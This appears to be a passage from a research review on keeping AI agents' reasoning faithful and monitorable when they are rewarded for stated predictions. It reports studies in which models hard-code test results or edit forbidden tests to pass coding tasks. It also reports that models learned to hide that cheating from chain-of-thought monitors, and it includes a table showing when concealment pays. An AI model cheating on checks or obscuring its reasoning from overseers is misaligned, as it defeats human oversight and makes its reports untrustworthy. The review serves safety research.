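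In the cups task, the test would replace "Possible: cups 2, 4" with "Possible: cup 4" just before the agent acts. An agent that uses the line should now answer cup 4. If the agent was about to answer, the reverse edit should make it lift another cup instead. For the coding agent, the test would change "test_parse will pass, 80%" to "test_parse will fail, 80%" and check whether the agent still submits. Rewording the forecast without changing its meaning is a useful control, since it should not change what the agent does.

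The reasoning above the forecast complicates the test. If the agent has just written three paragraphs on why the patch works, a forecast of failure contradicts them, and the agent may treat it as a mistake. In Sin and colleagues' setup, editing the agent's last belief line between turns would avoid this conflict, because the agent sees that line on the next turn but not its earlier reasoning. The agent could still work out the correct line from the recorded observations.

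If editing the line that states a prediction doesn't change the model's action, the line didn't drive the action on that turn, but it may still be an accurate report of what did. That might be enough for an overseer who only wants to know what the agent will do next.

### Predicting behaviour in altered cases

Another test is whether an observer who reads the reasoning can predict what the model would do in a different situation. Hase and Potts (2026) turn this test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They add a cue to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and the model reasons and answers. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. They check this prediction by running the first model without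 the cue.

Reasoning that leads the simulator to a correct prediction becomes a positive training example. If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model rewrites its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that works. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. This resembles a prediction reward in which the event to predict is the model's own behaviour. The model can still follow the cue, as long as its reasoning reveals whether the cue matters.

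After gpt-oss-120b was trained, the simulator caught 87% of its cue-driven answers on one set of logic questions, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, training beat the best alternative reasoning-effort setting by 35 points on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The trained model wrote things like "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" when it was deferring to the user. Most of the gain carried over to cues that it hadn't seen in training.

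The method did much less for other kinds of change. When the altered case was a related question, such as one asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answer also improved, so the model's answers had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative. Cues that argued against an answer were also difficult. With a larger model, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the cue training and the related-question training, so the model may have learned to report certain familiar influences rather than to describe its reasoning in general.

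Stated predictions suit this test well because many of them imply what the agent will do next. An observer who reads "Possible: cups 2, 4" can infer that the agent will answer cup 4 if cup 2 turns out to be empty. Researchers could check this by running the game from that point with cup 2 empty. They should compare this observer with one who sees the same game but not the belief line, since a good observer might predict the agent's answer from the lifted cups alone. For the coding agent, the altered case might be a repository in which test_parse is known to fail. If the agent submits there too, its prediction that the test would pass wasn't the reason it submitted.

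A good score covers only the kinds of change the researchers tried. The test also depends on the model writing down what matters, and training pressure can discourage it from doing so.

### Comparing the statement with internal activations

The behavioural tests leave Sin and colleagues' main finding ambiguous. When an untrained agent writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then answers cup 4, it might consider both cups possible and guess, in which case the statement is honest but the action is careless. Or its internal computation might already favour cup 4, perhaps for a bad reason, in which case the statement misreports its belief. The tests cannot distinguish these cases because the agent writes the same words and takes the same action in both.

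The model's activations could in principle show whether the agent is guessing against its own belief or misstating that belief in the line it writes. Researchers would train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the possible cups from the activations just before the agent writes its line. If the probe finds two possible cups, the agent is probably guessing against its belief. If it finds a strong preference for cup 4, that would suggest the line misstates the belief. Comparing the line and the probe's result with the simulator's exact probabilities would also show which belief the evidence supports.

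A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the action changes. Li and colleagues tried such a test on models looking for security holes, and their alterations worked only slightly better than random ones. Work by Kamel and others in 2025 used a model's internal states as a stand-in for its belief. Singh and colleagues cite that work but chose written beliefs because internal ones are hard to interpret and to check from outside. Written beliefs are therefore easier to grade, but they may not match the internal ones.

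In another internal method, researchers change the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. The method is better suited to a step like "metals conduct heat", which the model learned in training, than to "the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4", which the agent worked out from observations during the game and which isn't stored in its weights.

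### Forcing the action to depend on the statement

Instead of testing whether the model uses its reasoning, training can remove the alternatives. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, have a model read a question and write a short reasoning trace. They then delete the question, and the model has to produce the answer from the trace alone. The reward is

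ln P(answer | trace) − ln P₀(answer | trace₀)

where P is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer, and P₀ and trace₀ come from an untrained copy. A trace therefore earns more if it makes the correct answer more likely than the untrained model's trace does. A penalty for straying from the untrained model's style discourages private codes.

For comparison, the team trained a second model that still had access to the question when it answered. They then corrupted both models' traces with edits such as deleting words and changing characters. The last column shows how much more accuracy the trace-only model lost than the second model.

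| Questions | Untrained | Answers from trace only | Answers from trace and question | Extra loss from corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 points |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 points |
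| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 points |

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly, except on general knowledge. The greater sensitivity to corruption is partly a result of the setup, because a model that can still read the question can use it when the trace is corrupted. More interestingly, the trained model's traces also helped other models predict the answers, including the small and much older GPT-2, so the traces are probably not in a code that only the trained model can interpret.

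Viteri and colleagues caution that a trace can be sufficient without being faithful. The model could work out the answer while reading the question, then write a plausible derivation that leads to it. The final answer would then depend on a trace that doesn't describe how the model first reached it.

Agent-BRACE applies a similar restriction to agents. The model that chooses actions sees the goal, the current list of beliefs and the newest observation, but not the earlier history, so anything it needs to remember has to be in the list. In three text games, the 4-billion-parameter version succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.0% for an agent trained to act directly from the full history. The 3-billion-parameter version succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the direct agent. So having an agent act from its stated beliefs needn't make it worse, at least in games of this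 type, although the larger version did somewhat worse than the direct agent at cooking tasks.

The certainty words seem to affect the agent's choices. When Singh and colleagues trained a version with only "confirmed" and "unknown", success fell to 65.3% for the larger model and 68.3% for the smaller one. Removing the judge's scores for the beliefs lowered the larger model's average less, to 75.3%, and raised its success at cooking from 69.0% to 82.0%.

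Even with this restriction, the agent can act on the newest observation and ignore the list. The two models also train together, so "possible" could gradually come to mean "go there next". The judge discourages this by scoring each claim against the state of the game. Swapping the certainty words in a trained system and observing how the agent acts would show whether those words still have their ordinary meaning.

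### Does improving one measure improve the others?

If all these tests measured the same property, developers could train on the one that is easiest to run and expect scores on the others to improve too. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several reasoning traces, scored them with one measure of faithfulness, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace. They then evaluated the trained model with the other measures.

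Four of the measures follow Lanham and colleagues in cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, rewording it, or replacing it with meaningless dots. Training on one of these measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Some tension is unsurprising, since a model scores well on the rewording test by keeping its answer after an edit and on the mistake test by changing it.

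Training on the unlearning measure transferred more consistently, improving the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training on one of the four editing tests improved the unlearning measure in 40 of 48 cases. The improvements were often small. For example, training on the dots test raised the unlearning score for the science questions by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though even training directly on that score raised it only slightly more.

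Sun and colleagues left out tests that use cues, so their results don't show whether Hase and Potts's training method would improve performance on the editing tests. They also studied answers to fixed questions, not agents that state predictions and then act. An agent trained to wait while its belief line is open might therefore still fail an editing test, or give an observer little help in an altered game. Anyone relying on its stated predictions for either purpose would have to test them for that purpose separately.

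## Effects on the readability and monitoring of reasoning

Several AI companies try not to score reasoning traces during training. They read the traces to catch cheating, and they worry that a model will learn to write whatever scores well. A prediction reward at least partly violates this practice, because it scores something the model wrote before acting.

### Why developers leave traces unscored

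In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor one of OpenAI's most advanced models for cheating while it trained on coding tasks. The model found two ways to get past the unit tests without doing the work. GPT-4o caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning.

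Baker and colleagues tried penalising a less advanced model whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent could edit the tests in its tasks, although its instructions forbade it, and a program checked for cheating by undoing those edits and running the tests again. Without the penalty, the agent cheated more and more often, and the monitor, which read only the reasoning, caught nearly every case. With the penalty, the agent was at first more capable and cheated no more than the unpenalised one. After further training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning looked harmless and the monitor missed the cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model, which they call a "monitorability tax", in order to leave its reasoning traces alone.

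Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in writing. On hard tasks it may need to, because a long chain of steps doesn't fit into the computation behind a single token, so the intermediate results have to pass through the text. On easier tasks it may tend to write out its plans even though it doesn't need to. Training pressure probably affects the tendency more than the need. Stated predictions therefore seem vulnerable to that pressure, since an agent rarely has to write "80%" to run a test.

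Korbak and colleagues still think that scoring the reasoning itself (process supervision) might make models reason more safely. They also think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

Leaving the trace out of the score may not protect it anyway. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, shows that training can hide bad behaviour in the trace even when the monitor sees only the output. Suppose a developer penalises the coding agent whenever its final message admits to hard-coding a test result. The paper identifies two ways in which this can change the reasoning:

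- The agent learns to write harmless-looking messages, and the habit generalises to its reasoning.
- Each token depends on the tokens before it, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking message more likely. Training then reinforces that reasoning along with the message.

The paper also introduces two mitigations that improve both monitorability and task performance over ordinary training. In principle, using separate weights to generate the reasoning and the message should reduce the first problem, and not applying the message penalty to the reasoning tokens should reduce the second.

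Even training settings unrelated to monitoring might affect whether a model's reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. One run included a KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. The model's reasoning matched its actions in the run without the penalty, but not in the run with it. This is only one pair of runs, so the difference could have another cause.

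### An accidental penalty at Google

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

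These percentages measure different things. If the 26% is a fair guide to the amount of cheating, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end. Cases not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking the suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop even though cheating had increased.

Talk of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the accidental penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

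### How much accidental scoring is too much?

Other developers have made similar mistakes when training models that they released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) discusses three incidents at Anthropic. In the largest, the reward function had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

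Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks a simple audit would have caught this. With an error rate of 8%, a random sample of 100 reward inputs has a 99.98% chance of including at least one bad case. An earlier error had affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same sample would miss it about 99% of the time. A more sensitive test is to change the reasoning, leave everything else in the episode alone, and see whether the reward changes. Developers could also use this test on a prediction reward, to check that a scorer meant to read only a marked field ignores the surrounding text.

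It is easier to discover that a grader accidentally had access to a model's reasoning than to show that this did no harm. At OpenAI, language models that graded training attempts could read the reasoning in some cases, including about 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that its standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise raise.

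The rest is hard to remove because of the scale of the training. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders marked it down only then, they would mark down about 15 attempts in every million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its overall monitorability score. Redwood Research thinks it is plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training suppressed such admissions.

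The review's second calculation estimates that about 1.5 billion tokens carried some pressure on the reasoning, if training covered ten trillion tokens and access to the reasoning changed the grade in 1% of the affected attempts. That may be more training than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. OpenAI ran experiments in which, with one exception, more samples were under pressure than in any of its released models, and the properties it measured didn't change much. But properties may change at different speeds, and the experiments didn't measure rare admissions of bad goals.

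A prediction reward would usually apply to every attempt, so its developers have to argue that this kind of pressure on the reasoning is harmless, because they can't argue that the reward was applied too rarely to matter.

### Scoring traces to make them more informative

Some training pressure on reasoning traces seems useful. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version added a detail, such as a suggested answer or a fictional incentive to lie. They then trained models to describe what part the addition played in their decisions. One of their three training methods was reinforcement learning with judge models that scored the reasoning as well as the answer. All three methods generally improved measured monitorability.

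Fu and colleagues also show that the usual measurement can flatter a monitor. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 60% of the time with the suggestion and 30% of the time without it. The suggestion then caused at least half of those answers, but nobody can tell which half. If a monitor flags half of them, it may have caught every answer that the suggestion caused or none at all. In general, let T be the share of the target answers that the monitor flags, and let R be the smallest share that the suggestion can have caused. The true detection rate then lies between

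(T + R − 1) / R and T / R

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. The common measure reports only the upper limit. In one comparison, training raised a score based on the upper limit by 12 points and lowered the same score based on the lower limit by 6.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid judges and monitors altogether. They reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For a prompt x, the model writes several pairs of a trace z and an output o, and the reward for one pair is

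(1 / |o|) × [ln π(o | x, z) − ln π̄(o | x)]

Here |o| is the length of the output in tokens, π(o | x, z) is the probability the model gives the output after its own trace, and π̄(o | x) is the average of that probability over all traces in the group. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three in the group. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98. If the traces were interchangeable, the reward would be 0. A further term penalises changes in what the model does after a given trace, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

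One test of this training used a small coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the training and 37.4% after, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the term against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest solutions. Rewarding longer traces hardly helped, with only 3.9% of the cheating caught. Even at the highest detection rate, the monitor missed nearly half the cheating, so the training only partly fixes the problem.

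Anwar et al. and Baker et al. both applied a reward directly to the reasoning trace and got opposite results, so the effect depends on which kinds of text the reward favours.

### Which way does a prediction reward push?

In this example, a coding agent can either attempt a real fix, which has a 60% chance of passing the test, or hard-code the output needed to pass. Passing earns a reward of 1. The table compares three rewards: the outcome alone, the outcome with a penalty of 0.5 if a monitor detects an admission of cheating in the trace, and the outcome minus the Brier score of a forecast.

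| What the agent does | Outcome only | With trace penalty | With prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes and says so, "pass, 99%" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hard-codes and doesn't say so, "pass, 99%" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attempts a real fix, "pass, 60%" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The trace penalty gives the agent 0.50 more reward if it keeps quiet about cheating. The prediction reward gives it no new reason to hide cheating, because the test result is the same whatever the agent admits. But the prediction reward also increases how much more cheating earns than honest work, from 0.40 to 0.64, so an agent trained this way may cheat more.

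The best argument that the results on obfuscation don't carry over to graded forecasts is that an agent can satisfy a monitor by changing its text, but rewording a forecast doesn't change the test result. Accurate forecasts might also help a monitor catch an agent that admits nothing. For example, if the agent expects a visible test to pass and a hidden test of the same function to fail, that difference is itself suspicious.

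Even without an incentive to hide, the reasoning may not stay informative. The update still makes all the text before a good forecast more likely, just as training on an output score can change the reasoning before the output. That text will usually show how the model worked out what would happen, which is what a monitor needs to read, but only if the forecast depends on the reasoning. The forecast often didn't depend on it in the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues tested. When it doesn't, the reward puts little useful pressure on the reasoning, which can drift.

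An agent may also lose reward twice for a failed prediction. If a person or a preference model (a model trained to imitate people's ratings) sees "this will pass, 80%" next to a failed test, the agent may lose reward for looking incompetent as well as for its Brier score. It then has a reason to make safer forecasts, or to withhold them where it can. Developers can remove the direct penalty by hiding the forecasts from every other scorer. But if the agent has learned to look competent in its final messages, it is harder to keep that habit from spreading to its forecasts.

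The choice of checker also matters. VAGEN's judge model accepted stock sentences that fitted almost any board. An agent that writes for such a judge is in much the same position as Baker and colleagues' agents. A program that compares a predicted "pass" or "fail" with the test log can't reward a pleasing style.

The danger seems to depend heavily on the design. A prediction reward that uses a judge model to read free text has most of the features that caused trouble in the obfuscation experiments. If a fixed program reads a single field that no other scorer reads, the main cause is gone, but indirect effects on the reasoning remain.

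### Readable prose

A trace can stay honest and still become harder to read. Researchers don't agree on how to measure readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including having a strong language model judge whether a person could follow the trace, using a model to look for meaningless text, and collecting ratings from people. It points out that measures based on strong models may be of limited use when the overseer is much weaker than the model it oversees.

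Length limits are the best-measured pressure on readability. Anwar and colleagues trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. A judge model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether they contain all the reasoning behind the answer. The table gives the combined score, the geometric mean of the two.

| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
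|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The declines are modest, but they continued for as long as the training did. Because the score combines two properties, it doesn't show how much of the loss came from lower readability and how much from missing steps. On the science questions, the training for informative traces recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. A developer could therefore have fairly short traces while avoiding more than half of the loss.

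Prediction rewards can add to the cost of running an agent, because agents run for many steps and a forecast at each step adds text. If a developer adds a forecast field and then penalises length, the model may give only the number and leave out the reasoning behind it.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, find that training on outcomes alone sometimes improves monitorability early on, depending on how varied the data is and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. They attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. Better reasoning performance doesn't imply more transparent reasoning. Training also did not make the model's answers depend more on its reasoning, so an overseer shouldn't take the gain in monitorability as a sign of greater faithfulness.

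Outcome training can also make the reasoning incoherent, as it did with the forecaster that Turtel and colleagues trained. They penalized gibberish, which also puts pressure on the reasoning, but gives a model much less reason to hide its intentions than penalizing it for admitting to cheating does.

There is less evidence about fixed fields. A field such as "pass, trust" is easy to read but contains very little information, and even a field that takes full sentences can fill up with stock phrases, as VAGEN's did. It would be useful to score the field and the free reasoning separately, before and after training, because an average over the whole trace could hide a loss if the field improves while the reasoning becomes less detailed.

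### What each design exposes to training

The designs differ in which text the score reads and in how the training can still reach the rest.

| What gets scored | Text the score reads | How the free reasoning can still change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions in free reasoning | The whole trace, usually through a judge model | Directly | No part of the trace stays unscored |
| A marked field | The field | It gets credit for the forecast that follows it and shares weights with the field | The field can state only what its format allows |
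| The reply to a separate query | The reply | It shares weights with the reply | The reply may differ from what the agent relied on |
| The action | None | It gets credit for the action that follows it | Nothing directly rewards an accurate prediction |

Scoring predictions in free-form reasoning is the riskiest choice because the judge has to read the whole trace to find them, and the rest of the text might affect its grade. OpenAI's graders might have been affected in the same way.

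With a marked field, developers can reduce the exposure further by applying the prediction reward only to the tokens in that field. Anwar and colleagues use a similar separation, in which one part of their objective acts only on the trace and the other only on the output. Restricting the reward this way means the forecast's success or failure no longer directly trains the reasoning, so developers lose much of the denser feedback that made prediction rewards attractive.

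The training program can separate the forecast further from the reasoning by using a separate query. It copies the conversation at some point, asks the copy for a forecast, scores the reply, and leaves the original trace out of the update. The same weights write both, so training on the forecast could still affect the reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that this kind of spillover matters more at Anthropic than the accidents did, because the company's models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output. Using a second set of weights for the forecasts would prevent the spillover, but the forecasts would then come from a different model and might reveal little about what the agent itself expects.

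RLVB scores only the action, so it puts about as much training pressure on the reasoning trace as an ordinary outcome reward does. Training with RLVB still made the model's belief lines more cautious.

The ranking is based mostly on reasoning about mechanisms, because experiments on prediction rewards have focused on accuracy, calibration and task success. RLVB's tests of whether agents follow their belief lines come closest to measuring monitorability, but they don't show whether a monitor could catch an agent that cheats.

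The coding tasks of Baker and colleagues would suit a direct test, because a program can detect the cheating without reading the trace. Researchers could train copies of one model with each of the four designs and with an outcome reward alone, then measure what share of the cheating a monitor catches and how often the agent cheats without mentioning it. They would also need to measure how often each agent cheats overall, since a prediction reward might increase cheating without changing the monitor's accuracy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate the effects of the forecast's score and the outcome reward.

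The copy trained on outcomes alone is needed as a baseline because monitorability is also changing for other reasons. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. A developer who added a prediction reward to a new model and compared it with last year's model could easily blame the reward for a decline that would have happened anyway.
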